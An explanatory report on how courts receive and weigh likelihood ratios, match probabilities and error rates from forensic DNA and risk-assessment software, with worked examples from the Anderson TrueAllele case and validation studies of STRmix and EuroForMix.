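# Probability and error figures from forensic and risk-assessment software in court: how judges and juries weigh them, and how they can be checked

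## The numbers courts receive from software, and who weighs them

The DNA program TrueAllele calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion against a Pennsylvania man charged with gun possession, as Judge Bove recounts in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. The program's developer put the chance of error at about one in 146 trillion.

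Courts have heard DNA evidence since the 1980s. An analyst can sometimes compare two profiles by hand when each comes from a single person. As laboratories began to work with minute traces, often left by several people, they turned to software that models the mixture statistically, according to Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for US federal judges. This technique is usually called probabilistic genotyping. Other programs search databases of faces or fingerprints, and risk-assessment tools use a defendant's record to estimate whether he will miss court or be arrested again. The people who receive these numbers can seldom recalculate them. Lawyers and scientists disagree about how much weight judges and jurors give the figures, and about whether anyone outside the company or laboratory can check them. Both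 disputes are hard to follow without knowing what each number means.

### What each number answers

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are if one hypothesis is true (the suspect contributed DNA) than if a rival hypothesis is true (someone else did). A ratio above one supports the first hypothesis, one below one supports the rival, and a ratio of one supports neither. The opinion in Anderson mistakenly describes a "positive" ratio as pointing to the suspect, but every likelihood ratio is positive.

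The likelihood ratio depends on which two hypotheses are compared, as well as on the DNA. The University of Washington's *Reporting Likelihood Ratios*, a set of teaching slides, calculates three different ratios for the same stain and suspect. The stain shows four genetic variants at one location, each with a frequency of 10 percent in the population. A person carries two variants at each location. One known person, say the complainant, has two of the four, and the suspect has the other two. If both sides accept that the complainant contributed, the only issue is whether the suspect or a stranger supplied the remaining pair. A stranger has that pair with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. The ratio is 417 if the complainant and the suspect are compared with two strangers, and 8 if the suspect and one stranger are compared with two strangers.

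Even a well-chosen ratio usually concerns only whose DNA is in the sample, not how it got there or whether that person committed a crime. The same slides describe a British case in which police arrested Adam Scott for rape after a laboratory put the chance that an unrelated person's DNA would match at about one in a billion. Investigators eventually traced the match to contamination.

The random match probability, an older figure, is the chance that an unrelated person picked at random would match the trace. Analysts calculate it by multiplying the frequencies of genetic variants. In Kaye's example, two variants with frequencies of 10 and 50 percent occur together in 2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 10 percent, of people. Ten independent locations of that kind would give one in ten billion. For a clean match to a trace from one person, the likelihood ratio is roughly the inverse of the random match probability.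 The random match probability is not the chance that the suspect is innocent, and it doesn't account for relatives. According to a National Academies case study, in McDaniel v. Brown (2010) the US Supreme Court identified two errors in a DNA analyst's testimony. The analyst had equated the random match probability with the probability that someone else was the source, and had understated the chance that one of the defendant's brothers would match.

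A similarity score measures how alike two images or prints are on one program's own scale. In face recognition, police upload a photograph, such as a surveillance still, and the software returns several candidates from a database for an officer to follow up. A high score does not show how probable it is that both pictures are of the same person, because that also depends on how many strangers would score as high, and a larger database contains more lookalikes. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, cites a 2016 report's estimate that nearly half of American adults are in a police face-recognition network. The guide reports no known case, when it was written, of a court admitting such output as identification evidence at trial, though its use for leads had contributed to false accusations.

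A risk score estimates what share of people with a recorded history similar to the defendant's missed court or had a new arrest within some period. A judge who reads "30 percent" or "high" learns about that group, but can't tell from the score which of its members would miss court or be arrested. An arrest is also an imperfect sign of an offence, and how much risk justifies holding someone in jail is a legal judgement that no score can settle.

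The false-positive rate is the share of cases with no true link in which the method reports one. In Anderson, the developer cited a study with a rate of 0.005 percent, or one in 20,000. The share of reported links that are false is a different figure, because it also depends on how many of the comparisons involved a true link. The false-positive rate also describes only yes-or-no classifications, a limit that matters more for software that reports a score. The National Academies advise judges to consider separately whether a program's classifications are reliable and whether its scores are, since it is hard to tell from a low false-positive rate whether a particular likelihood ratio is accurate.

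A bare "accuracy" percentage is the least informative of these figures, because it merges both kinds of error and doesn't show how common true cases are. In a medical example from the University of Washington slides, a mammogram is 90 percent accurate both for women with a malignant tumour and for women without one, and 1 percent of the women tested have a tumour. Out of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with a tumour test positive, and so do 99 of the 990 without one. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of having a tumour, or 8.3 percent, though most physicians estimate about 75 percent. A machine that always answered "no tumour" would be right for 99 percent of these women but would miss every tumour.

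### Bayes' rule and the prosecutor's fallacy

What a fact-finder wants is the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence. Bayes' rule supplies it, and Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, gives the rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. Writing Hp for the prosecution's hypothesis, Hd for the defence's and E for the evidence, with a vertical bar for "given":

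P(Hp | E) / P(Hd | E) = [P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)] × [P(Hp) / P(Hd)]

Suppose that any of 10,000 people could have left a trace, that nothing else singles out the suspect, and that the software reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The prior odds that the suspect left the trace are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 1,000 gives odds of 1,000 to 9,999, which is a probability of 1,000/10,999, or about 9 percent. Counting the people who match gives the same result. If one person in 1,000 would match by chance, about ten of the other 9,999 people match, so the suspect is one of about eleven.

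The prosecutor's fallacy is to read the probability of the evidence given innocence as the probability of innocence given the evidence. In this example, it turns a 1-in-1,000 chance of a coincidental match into a 99.9 percent probability that the suspect is the source. Cuellar describes the same mistake with likelihood ratios, where treating the ratio as the posterior odds assumes prior odds of one. That means assuming the suspect was as likely as not to be the source before anyone examined the trace.

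A match statistic is easily misstated as the probability that the defendant is not the source. 600 Camp's *Lies, damn lies, and statistics*, a legal blog post, describes a trial in which an expert explained that one person in 4,100 would match a sample as strongly as the defendant did. In closing, the prosecutor spoke of "the 1 in 4,100 chance that it's not him", and the defendant did not object. If 10,000 people had been equally plausible sources and there had been no other evidence, the chance that it was not him would have been about 71 percent. There may well have been other evidence, which would lower that figure, but the probability cannot be calculated from the match statistic alone. The expert in Anderson described a match to the defendant as "11.5 trillion times more probable than a coincidental match", which a listener could also mistake for the odds that the defendant left the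 DNA.

Cuellar's example comes from a real homicide case with altered details. Police found a zipper pull tab in the defendant's yard that was consistent with the victim's jacket, and the prosecutor argued that a chance match was very unlikely. About 5 million consistent zippers had been ordered for the state. Cuellar guesses that another 500 million tabs were of other kinds, and obtains a likelihood ratio of 101, prior odds of 1 to 505 million and posterior odds of about 1 to 5 million. A larger guess can produce a large ratio without changing the posterior odds, so Cuellar's worry that these values are sensitive to the guess does not apply to the posterior odds. With ten times as many other tabs, the ratio would rise to about 1,000 and the prior odds would shrink by the same factor.

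But the calculation has its own weakness, because it treats every tab in the state as equally likely to turn up in that yard, whatever else the police knew about the man. Kaye calls the same reasoning the defendant's fallacy. If the random match probability is one in a million and the metropolitan area has 3.6 million people, defense counsel may argue that the DNA proves nothing because three or four residents would match. But the DNA has narrowed millions of candidates to a handful, and the other evidence rarely leaves all of them equally suspect.

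When a likelihood ratio is in the trillions, the prior hardly matters. Even if the suspect starts as one of eight billion equally likely people, a ratio of 11.5 trillion gives posterior odds above 1,400 to 1. But such a ratio may overstate the evidence, because a false match can come from a mislabelled or contaminated sample as well as from coincidence. If laboratory errors produce a false match in one of every 1,000 comparisons with people who were not the source, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 at most, however small the random match probability. Kaye notes that US courts have been unreceptive to figures that combine the risks of coincidence and laboratory error. Some experts also deny that they can give a meaningful error probability for a particular case, and a general error rate does not reflect the protection the defence gets from a chance to retest the sample.

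### Gatekeepers and fact-finders

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether jurors hear the figure. Federal courts apply the Daubert test, named after a 1993 Supreme Court decision and now based on Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge considers whether anyone has tested the method or could test it, its error rate, peer review, the standards that govern it and its acceptance in the relevant field. No single factor is required. The party offering the evidence must show that the method is more likely than not to be reliable, as a 2023 amendment to the rule made explicit. Bove stresses that this is a lower standard than showing that the result is correct.

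Some states keep the older Frye test, from a 1923 decision, under which the method must have won general acceptance among scientists in the field, so one program can face different tests in different courts. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele® Admissibility*, the developer's own list of rulings, includes a Frye hearing in Florida in 2018, a Daubert hearing in Georgia in 2023 and a hearing under Connecticut's Porter standard in February 2026, all of which ended in admission. But NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a page from the US association of criminal defence lawyers, reports that a federal district judge excluded DNA evidence in 2025 because of gaps in the particular laboratory's capability and because the sample was unusually difficult, since six biological relatives had used the same comforter.

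Once the judge admits a figure, the jury decides how much weight to give it, after cross-examination and alongside the other evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the jurors supply the prior odds. Cuellar argues that experts should therefore never state a posterior probability, because doing so would require them to judge evidence outside their expertise. How jurors should combine the ratio with their prior odds is less clear. In the English case R v Adams, a defence expert took jurors through Bayes' rule step by step, and the Court of Appeal objected that this intruded on the jury's role. Cuellar also reports a more basic objection from the statisticians Lund and Iyer, who hold that Bayesian reasoning does not justify jurors in adopting someone else's ratio as their own. They think the expert should give jurors the information to form their own assessment,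 which might include doubts about the expert.

Many figures never reach a jury. Anderson pleaded guilty after losing the admissibility hearing, and in such cases the defendant and the lawyers weigh the number. At bail hearings and most sentencings, a judge decides alone. The federal evidence rules largely do not apply in these proceedings, so a risk score can influence the outcome without first passing a Daubert hearing. In many countries outside the common-law tradition, professional judges also decide the facts at trial, alone or with lay members. The University of Dundee's introduction to likelihood ratios for non-experts addresses judges both as gatekeepers and as fact-finders. A judge who does both jobs may have to disregard a figure after seeing it.

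### Over-reliance and unverifiable figures

Over-reliance means giving a figure more weight than its demonstrated accuracy supports. Under-weighting means giving it less, and the defendant's fallacy is one way to do that. Suppose a laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of one billion, but its tests show a false match in one of every 1,000 comparisons with people who were not the source. A juror starts from prior odds of 1 to 9,999 and ends at a probability of 50 percent. That is far too low judged by the reported ratio, which would justify a probability above 99.99 percent, but far too high judged by the test record, which supports about 9 percent. Whether an experiment finds over-reliance or under-weighting can therefore depend on which benchmark the experimenters chose. According to Kaye, the research does not clearly support the fear that tiny match probabilities overwhelm jurors.

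A stated probability is unverifiable if no feasible test, or no test open to the other party, could show it to be wrong. Some probabilities are too extreme to test. To expect to see even one error at a rate of one in 146 trillion, a laboratory would need to run about 146 trillion comparisons with people known not to have contributed to the sample. Kaye writes that some scientists hesitate to attribute DNA to one person partly because the models cannot be tested at such extremes. British practice caps reported random match probabilities at one in a billion, although critics quoted in Kaye's chapter regard the cap as a relic of a time when laboratories examined fewer locations on the genome.

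In other cases a feasible test exists, but one side lacks the means to run it. Developers often claim that their source code, the program text that does the calculation, is a trade secret. According to the National Academies, courts largely accepted such claims until recently, though at least two rulings in DNA cases went the other way. Sometimes the defence has partial access. In Anderson, it could run TrueAllele on other profiles but could not read the code, so it could look for wrong outputs more easily than for their cause. A court can order disclosure of source code to the defence, but it cannot make 146 trillion test comparisons feasible.

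## How a likelihood ratio is computed, and why very large ones cannot be checked

The same statistical model produced both the likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion in Anderson and the error chance of one in 146 trillion, so the second figure is not an independent check on the first.

### From peaks to genotypes

Forensic laboratories copy a DNA sample at 10 to 25 locations where people differ in how many times a short sequence repeats. A typical location has about 15 variants of different lengths, called alleles. Each person carries two alleles per location. This makes about 100 pairs possible at each location and a trillion trillion combinations across a dozen locations, according to *Efficient construction of match strength distributions for uncertain multi-locus genotypes* (2018) by Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and developed the TrueAllele software. A machine sorts the copied fragments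 by length and plots them as peaks. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height shows roughly how much of that allele the sample contained.

With plenty of DNA from one person, the analyst can read the pair of alleles directly from the graph. In a very small or mixed sample, alleles can go missing ("drop-out"), stray ones can appear ("drop-in"), and the copying process leaves small false peaks ("stutter"). Repeating the test doesn't easily show which alleles are really there. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value* that repetition divides an already tiny sample into smaller portions, which typically give different results each time.

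The first human choice is which peaks to use. Many laboratories ignore peaks below a set height, and this cutoff can greatly change the ratio. Perlin's *LR Distributions and Error Rates* (2025) gives an example from a US drug case, United States v. Sandoval, in which the defence had found a DNA mixture on a bag of methamphetamine. With a cutoff of 90 units, the program STRmix used 11 peaks and gave a ratio of about 1/3. At 40 units, the setting in the laboratory's report, it used 24 peaks and gave 1/24. At 20 units, it used 38 peaks and gave about one in 30 million. TrueAllele, a rival program with no cutoff, used 210 peaks and gave about one in 1.2 million. All four ratios are below 1 and so support the same conclusion, but the three from STRmix differ by a factor of nearly nine million. Perlin has a commercial interest in this comparison. A study by Virginia's state laboratory, in public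 records released to the US privacy organisation EPIC (2015), also describes TrueAllele as using much of the weak-peak data that other methods leave out.

The number of contributors is another choice. Two people can show at most four alleles at a location, so five genuine peaks mean at least three people. But people share alleles, and a faint contributor's alleles may be missing, so counting peaks gives only a minimum. Fenton and colleagues hold that nobody can determine the number conclusively. They report from their own casework that a different number can drastically change the conclusion about whether a particular person contributed, although other researchers have claimed that a wrong number has no significant effect. In some of Fenton and colleagues' cases, the prosecution hypothesis needed an extra contributor once it included the defendant.

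The program then tests how well different combinations of alleles account for the peak heights. Suppose one of two contributors supplied 80 percent of the DNA and the other 20 percent, and the peaks at one location add up to 1,000 units. Each of the major contributor's two alleles should add about 400 units, and each of the minor contributor's about 100. The graph shows allele A at 510 units, B at 390 and C at 100. If the major contributor has the pair AB and the minor has AC, the expected heights are 500, 400 and 100, a close fit. If the minor contributor has BC instead, the expected heights are 400, 500 and 100, a worse fit. The program keeps the worse-fitting combination but gives it a lower probability. How much lower depends on how far the model allows peak heights to vary and on the probability it assigns to an allele going undetected.

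Some programs take those settings from a laboratory's earlier measurements. According to the trial court's ruling in *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), Perlin testified at the hearing that TrueAllele learns them from the evidence itself, which may take a day instead of five minutes. This removes one set of laboratory choices, but someone still had to write the equations that connect amounts of DNA to peak heights.

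With 100 candidate pairs per person, three contributors can combine in a million ways at a single location, and the program must also estimate how much DNA each of them left. It therefore uses a form of random sampling called Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts from a guess, proposes a random change, and accepts or rejects the change based on how well the new combination explains the peaks. It occasionally accepts a worse combination to avoid getting stuck. After many thousands of steps, the share of steps spent on a pair estimates that pair's probability. Because the steps are random, two runs on the same data can give different ratios, and people have to decide how long to run the program and how much disagreement to tolerate.

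### From genotypes to a ratio

The program uses the suspect's profile at the next stage. Slides from NIST, the US standards institute, show the calculation for a shirt and a suspect, Nelson Clifford. At one location, the program used the evidence to assign a probability of 47 percent to the pair of alleles that matched Clifford's, and 13 percent of the reference population has that pair. The ratio is therefore 47/13, or about 3.6. If the program had been certain of the pair, the ratio would have been 100/13, or about 7.7, so doubt about the genotype lowers the figure. Multiplying the ratios from all the locations gave 182,000.

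That multiplication assumes that the locations are independent, and the 13 percent depends on whose frequencies the analyst uses. Real populations contain subgroups whose members share alleles more often than would be expected from the overall frequencies. Analysts can correct for this, which lowered the ratio for one of Perlin's test mixtures from about 536,000 to about 315,000. TrueAllele also prevents any single location from reducing the ratio by a factor of more than 100. This limit protects a true contributor whose allele is missing from the data, but its size is also a choice.

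The ratio also depends on the alternative hypothesis. In Anderson, the software compared the defendant with "another Caucasian", presumably unrelated to him. Fenton and colleagues object that "an unrelated person left the DNA" is not the opposite of "the defendant left it", because it leaves out relatives. The probability that the defendant was the source can therefore fall even when the ratio is above one. Suppose that, before the DNA findings, the probability of being the source is 10 percent for the defendant, 10 percent for his brother and 80 percent for strangers. The findings have a probability of 1 percent if the defendant left the DNA, 50 percent if his brother did and 0.1 percent if a stranger did. Comparing the defendant with a stranger gives a ratio of 10 in favour of the prosecution, but the probability that the defendant was the source drops from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

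### Where one in 146 trillion comes from

There is a mathematical limit on how often a non-contributor can get a high ratio, provided the model is right. Write p(g) for the frequency of genotype g in the population and q(g) for the probability the program gives to g after analysing the evidence. A person with genotype g gets the ratio q(g)/p(g). Non-contributors have genotype g with probability p(g), so their average ratio is

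Σ p(g) × q(g)/p(g) = Σ q(g) = 1

No ratio is negative. If more than one non-contributor in x had a ratio of x or higher, those people alone would pull the average above 1. Therefore

P(ratio ≥ x, given a non-contributor) ≤ 1/x

A four-genotype example from slides by Cybergenetics (2017) makes the argument concrete. The last column adds up to the average ratio.

| Genotype | Population frequency, p | Probability after the evidence, q | Ratio, q/p | p × ratio |
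|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.00 |

A quarter of non-contributors get a ratio of 2, which is within the limit of one half.

For a ratio of 11.5 trillion, the limit is one in 11.5 trillion. Brann recounts that Perlin, the developer, testified that TrueAllele had computed match statistics for "all people on earth and all possible genotypes" and compared them with Anderson's. The result was an error rate of "one in 146 trillion people", and 146 trillion is about 18,000 times the number of people alive. The rate is about 13 times smaller than the limit because Perlin calculated the share of high ratios instead of using the general limit.

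Nobody compared that many people, and the method in Perlin's *Reporting match error* (2018) doesn't require it. At each location, the program lists the 100 or so possible pairs with their ratios and population frequencies. It then combines the locations mathematically, much as you can calculate the chance of seven heads in ten coin tosses without writing down all 1,024 sequences. This gives the whole distribution of ratios for non-contributors in a fraction of a second. The error figure, which Perlin calls the "probability of misleading evidence", is the share of that distribution at or above the defendant's ratio.

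The figure is so large because it comes from multiplying the results for separate locations. As a rough illustration, if one non-contributor in 26 fitted the evidence as well as the defendant at each of ten independent locations, one in 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, would fit at all ten. If the true share were one in 20 at each location, the result would be about one in 10 trillion, so a modest error repeated at every location would change the answer about fourteenfold.

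Another set of slides by Cybergenetics (2017) shows why the calculated figure can fall far below 1/x. In its example, a ratio of 4,893 has an error chance of one in 28.7 million. Genotypes that reach 4,893 have an average ratio 2.4 times as high, and the program calculates only a one-in-2,448 chance that the contributor has one of them. By that calculation, very few true contributors would fit the evidence as well as the matching person did. Multiplying 4,893 by 2.4 and by 2,448 gives the 28.7 million.

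All of this assumes that p and q are correct. The ratio is q divided by p, so a mistake in either one affects both the ratio and its error figure. In the four-genotype example, suppose the people who might really have left the trace are mostly one family, and 60 percent of them have genotype 4. Then 60 percent get a ratio of 2, although the supposed maximum is 50 percent, and the program still reports 25 percent. Anderson's lawyers similarly objected that the figure came from "the same math and operation of the same program being queried". Brann agreed that it was not an error rate for the method, but he admitted the evidence because of validation studies.

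Perlin's 2025 slides include results that can test calculated error figures for exclusions, but not for matches. When a ratio is below one, the program calculates how rarely a true contributor would get a ratio that low. The slides concern a homicide case, United States v. Mills, in which two items gave ratios below 1 in 70 million. For comparison, they list validation results for 20 people who each apparently supplied between 1 and 5 percent of a mixture. Seven of them got ratios below one. Perlin argues that these errors were mild because the lowest ratio was about 1 in 3,100.

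But the calculated error chances for the seven ranged from one in 234 to one in 1.2 million. If those chances were accurate, a group of 20 true contributors should produce fewer than 0.1 such cases on average, and this one produced seven. The group is small and its members left very little DNA, so the result can't be applied to a match in the trillions. It does suggest that the calculated chances can be far too low for contributors who leave so little DNA.

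### What counting can support

An error rate measured by counting errors does not depend on the model in this way. Suppose the true error rate is r and a laboratory makes n independent comparisons with non-contributors. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for r gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A laboratory that sees no errors in a million comparisons can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below three in a million.

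To support a figure of one in 146 trillion, a laboratory would need about 438 trillion comparisons without an error, equivalent to testing everyone on earth against about 55,000 mixtures. Smaller studies can still show that an extreme figure is wrong. If the real rate were one in 10,000, a million comparisons would produce about 100 errors. But smaller studies can't distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in 146 trillion, because either would probably produce no errors.

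The comparisons must also be independent. Perlin cited a study with a million comparisons, in which 100 genotypes from evidence were each compared with 10,000 random profiles. If the software fails on certain kinds of mixture, perhaps because it assumes the wrong number of contributors, the study provides closer to 100 chances to detect the problem than a million. Zero failures in 100 would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 percent. If researchers generate the random profiles from the same frequency tables that the program uses, adding more profiles will not expose a mistake in the tables.

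A false-positive rate that pools all ratios can mostly reflect weak false matches. The developer's rate of one in 20,000 seems to count every non-contributor with a ratio above one. (The slide gives the cutoff as zero, which makes sense only on a logarithmic scale.) The same slide gives a rate of one in a million for ratios above 100, so about 98 percent of the false positives had ratios of 100 or below. A defence lawyer who applied the pooled rate to a ratio of 11.5 trillion could greatly overstate the risk of a chance match. A prosecutor who cited it as proof that the 11.5 trillion is accurate would be relying on cases that are barely relevant to a ratio that large. Perlin himself calls such yes-or-no error rates "simplistic and irrelevant" because the chance of error depends on the size of the ratio.

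His figures for five-person mixtures also show that the highest false ratio depends on the number of comparisons. It was about 370 in 500 comparisons with non-contributors and about 38,000 in five million. The ratio in Anderson is still some 300 million times larger, so these comparisons do not reach the range of the disputed figure.

### Errors outside the model

Neither the 1/x limit nor the calculated error rate covers a swapped tube, a contaminated glove or a fault in the code. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence* (2003), combine such gross errors with the risk of coincidence in one formula. Let m be the random match probability and e the chance that a gross error would produce a match with someone who was not the source. If a true source always matches, the likelihood ratio for a reported match is

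1 / [m + e × (1 − m)]

The denominator is the share of people who match by coincidence plus a fraction e of everyone else. For a mixture, 1/R can replace m, where R is the ratio the software reports. The table gives the resulting values for two illustrative error chances.

| Ratio reported by the software | Value if e is 1 in 10,000 | Value if e is 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 909 | 999 |
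| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,901 |
| 1 million | 9,901 | 500,000 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 999,001 |
| 11.5 trillion | 10,000 | 1 million |

Once the likelihood ratio R is much larger than 1/e, where e is the chance of an error, the value of the evidence depends almost entirely on e. If e is one in 10,000, the evidence has an effective likelihood ratio of about 10,000 whether R is a billion or 11.5 trillion.

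However, e is not the same as a laboratory's overall error rate. Many mistakes hide a true match, and a swapped tube implicates the suspect only if his DNA, or DNA resembling it, ends up in the wrong place. The value of e also differs between cases. If an independent laboratory tests a second swab and gets the same result, a sample swap becomes a much less plausible explanation. Running the same program again does not rule out a fault in its code, because both runs use the same code.

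A recommendation by German forensic geneticists allows an expert to tell the court, when the likelihood ratio is above 30 billion, that there is no reasonable doubt about who left the DNA. Biedermann and Kotsoglou reject this in *Scientific imperialism*. In their view, an expert could justify naming the source only if the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds exceeded the harm of a false attribution relative to that of a missed one. The expert has no authority to set the prior odds or weigh those harms. The possibility of gross error strengthens their case. If the prior odds are one to a million, a ratio of 30 billion taken at face value gives posterior odds of 30,000 to 1 that the suspect is the source. Allowing for a one in 10,000 chance of gross error changes the odds to about 100 to 1 against.

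### Whether a ratio needs a statement of uncertainty

Lund and Iyer (2017), both at NIST, argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that an expert who reports a ratio should also show how much it depends on the choices made in computing it. They deny that Bayes' rule justifies jurors in adopting an expert's ratio, so they want jurors to know how much their own ratio might differ from the expert's.

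Part of their argument concerns the denominator of the ratio, which averages the probability of the findings over all the ways someone else could have left the trace, weighting each by its plausibility. Suppose the findings are certain if the defendant left the trace, but have a probability of one in a billion if a stranger did and one in 100,000 if the defendant's brother did. A juror who ignores the brother gets a ratio of one billion, while one who gives him 1 percent of the weight among the alternatives gets about 10 million. The expert cannot know which weight a juror would choose.

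Lund and Iyer propose setting criteria for a reasonable model, then calculating the range of likelihood ratios produced by all the models that meet them. Repeating this with stricter and looser criteria yields what they call an "uncertainty pyramid". They accept that a ratio can be useful without this analysis when there is enough test data to give the number some meaning.

A party in an Australian case used the argument within two weeks, according to Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*. They call it a "straw man" because, they write, no one has ever proposed that jurors must adopt the expert's ratio. The expert explains the hypotheses, methods and validation and is cross-examined, and jurors then accept, reject or modify the figure. In their view, a ratio also has no "true value" to be uncertain about, because it describes a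 state of knowledge. They consider sensitivity analysis good practice but say that courts already explore an expert's assumptions, "sometimes in depth". They worry that demanding calculations and ample data for every ratio would excuse less quantitative experts from reasoning logically at all.

The evidence favours Lund and Iyer on the size of the problem. Changing one setting changed the Sandoval ratios by a factor of millions, and a court that saw only the laboratory's 1/24 would not have known. Lund and Iyer's remedy is less convincing. Someone must still decide which models are reasonable, and the three cutoffs in Sandoval were not equally good, since the higher ones discarded usable data. A range that included every defensible setting might be so wide that jurors ignored it. It would also not account for swapped samples or coding faults unless someone added them separately.

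The claim that courts already examine the basis of a ratio is only partly true of Anderson. Questioning over a two-day hearing brought out how the developer had calculated the figure of one in 146 trillion, and the judge saw that it was not an error rate for the method. But his opinion mentions no recalculation of the 11.5 trillion figure with another number of contributors or a different model. Anderson then pleaded guilty, so no jury heard a cross-examination on the point. One case cannot establish what courts usually do, but this one shows that a court can admit a ratio after a contested hearing without the sensitivity analysis that both sides recommend.

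Gittelson and colleagues offer a better answer, which is calibration. If a program's ratios are sound, a ratio near 1,000 should occur about 1,000 times as often for contributors as for non-contributors, and researchers can check this by counting. For a ratio near 11.5 trillion, they would need to test trillions of non-contributors before they could expect to see even one such ratio. An uncertainty range would help little more at that level, because without counts it would also depend on which models its makers considered reasonable.

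## Validation studies: testing the software on samples with known answers

Nobody knows for certain who touched the gun in Anderson, so it can't be used to count a program's errors. In a validation study, the laboratory knows whose DNA is in the sample because it mixes DNA from volunteers in chosen amounts. It runs the mixture through its usual equipment and gives the resulting peaks to the software, which compares the mixture with each contributor and with people whose DNA was left out. A likelihood ratio above one for a non-contributor is a false inclusion, and a ratio below one for a contributor is a false exclusion.

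The counts depend heavily on which mixtures and which people the laboratory chooses. Brann cites a study in which STRmix correctly excluded 99.1 percent of 300,000 non-contributors, leaving about 2,700 false inclusions, or one in 111. Perlin cited a rate of one in 20,000 for TrueAllele, which is about 180 times lower. The two figures cannot be used to rank the programs, because they come from different samples and the TrueAllele figure does not come from mixtures with known contributors.

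### The Virginia study of TrueAllele

That figure comes from Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*. Three of the five authors worked for Cybergenetics, which developed the program, and the other two for Virginia's state laboratory. The laboratory had adopted a stricter manual method that left many mixtures with weak or inconclusive results. It sent Cybergenetics data from real cases, leaving out items that were easy to interpret by hand. The company reported on 92 items, mostly mixtures of two or three people, from 72 cases.

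TrueAllele made 111 comparisons with people connected to the cases, and 101 of them gave a ratio above one. To measure false inclusions, the researchers compared each genotype the program had inferred in those 101 comparisons with 10,000 random profiles from each of three populations (Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), for a total of 3.03 million comparisons. They counted any ratio above one as an error and found 133, or about one in 23,000. Of these, 100 were below 10, and the highest was about 6,000.

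The random profiles belonged to simulated people, whose alleles a computer drew from the same population frequencies that TrueAllele used to calculate the ratios. The test therefore could not reveal a mistake in those frequencies. It also included none of the suspects' brothers or cousins.

The study is less informative about true contributors because Perlin and colleagues did not know whether the 101 people had really left DNA. They argued that the low false-positive rate made it safe to assume so. But that rate applies to random strangers, and a suspect's DNA can resemble the real contributor's more closely than a stranger's would, for instance if the two are related.

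Their argument that the ratios are accurate is weaker still. They reasoned that a varied set of mixtures should produce evidence of every strength, from very weak to very strong, and the logarithms of the 101 ratios were spread about evenly between 1 and 23. But an even spread doesn't show that the ratios are accurate, because the spread would have been just as even if the program had doubled every logarithm, turning a ratio of a million into a trillion.

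Analysing DNA by hand is not necessarily safer than using the software. In five cases, an older manual method supported a match and TrueAllele did not. In one of them, the manual statistic was about 1.1 million in favour of a match, while TrueAllele's likelihood ratio was about 1 in 1,700. The laboratory re-examined all five cases and agreed with TrueAllele's results. The manual method did not use peak heights, so it could include someone whose DNA would not have produced peaks of the observed sizes.

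### Counting errors on public mixtures

In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* (2021), NIST researchers Riman, Iyer and Vallone tested STRmix, a commercial program, and EuroForMix, an open-source one, on mixtures with known contributors. They used 428 mixtures from PROVEDIt, a public collection of laboratory samples. The DNA came from 22 people, and some of it was damaged or present in tiny amounts. For each program, they made 1,257 comparisons with contributors and 1,257 with non-contributors, who were real people from a NIST dataset.

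| People in the mixture | Comparisons of each kind | False inclusions, STRmix | False inclusions, EuroForMix | False exclusions, STRmix | False exclusions, EuroForMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 308 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 441 | 2 | 41 | 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 508 | 14 | 162 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 1,257 | 17 | 209 | 26 | 6 |

EuroForMix falsely included about 12 times as many people as STRmix, but it missed fewer true contributors. Its ratios tended to be higher for everyone, partly because of the calculation method the researchers chose. A higher cutoff would have removed many of its false inclusions but added more false exclusions. The researchers therefore tried every possible cutoff, and found no statistically significant difference in how well the two programs separated contributors from non-contributors. None of the false inclusions was strong. The highest ratio for a non-contributor was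 587 from STRmix and 167 from EuroForMix.

Two of the false exclusions arose from the software's search and had little to do with the DNA. STRmix gave two true contributors a ratio of zero, while EuroForMix gave each of them a ratio above a billion billion. In each case STRmix's random search had missed the correct pair of alleles at one location, so the ratio there was zero. The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at all locations, so it was also zero. When the search ran for ten times as many steps, STRmix also gave both people ratios above a billion billion. An analyst would probably notice such a zero in casework, since nearly all the other locations supported inclusion.

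Riman and colleagues gave both programs the correct number of contributors. A laboratory with a crime-scene sample has to estimate that number before running the software, and the study did not test this step. When laboratories followed their own procedures in an interlaboratory test, only 79 percent of their estimates were correct. Most of the wrong ones were too high, which usually affects the ratio less than an estimate that is too low.

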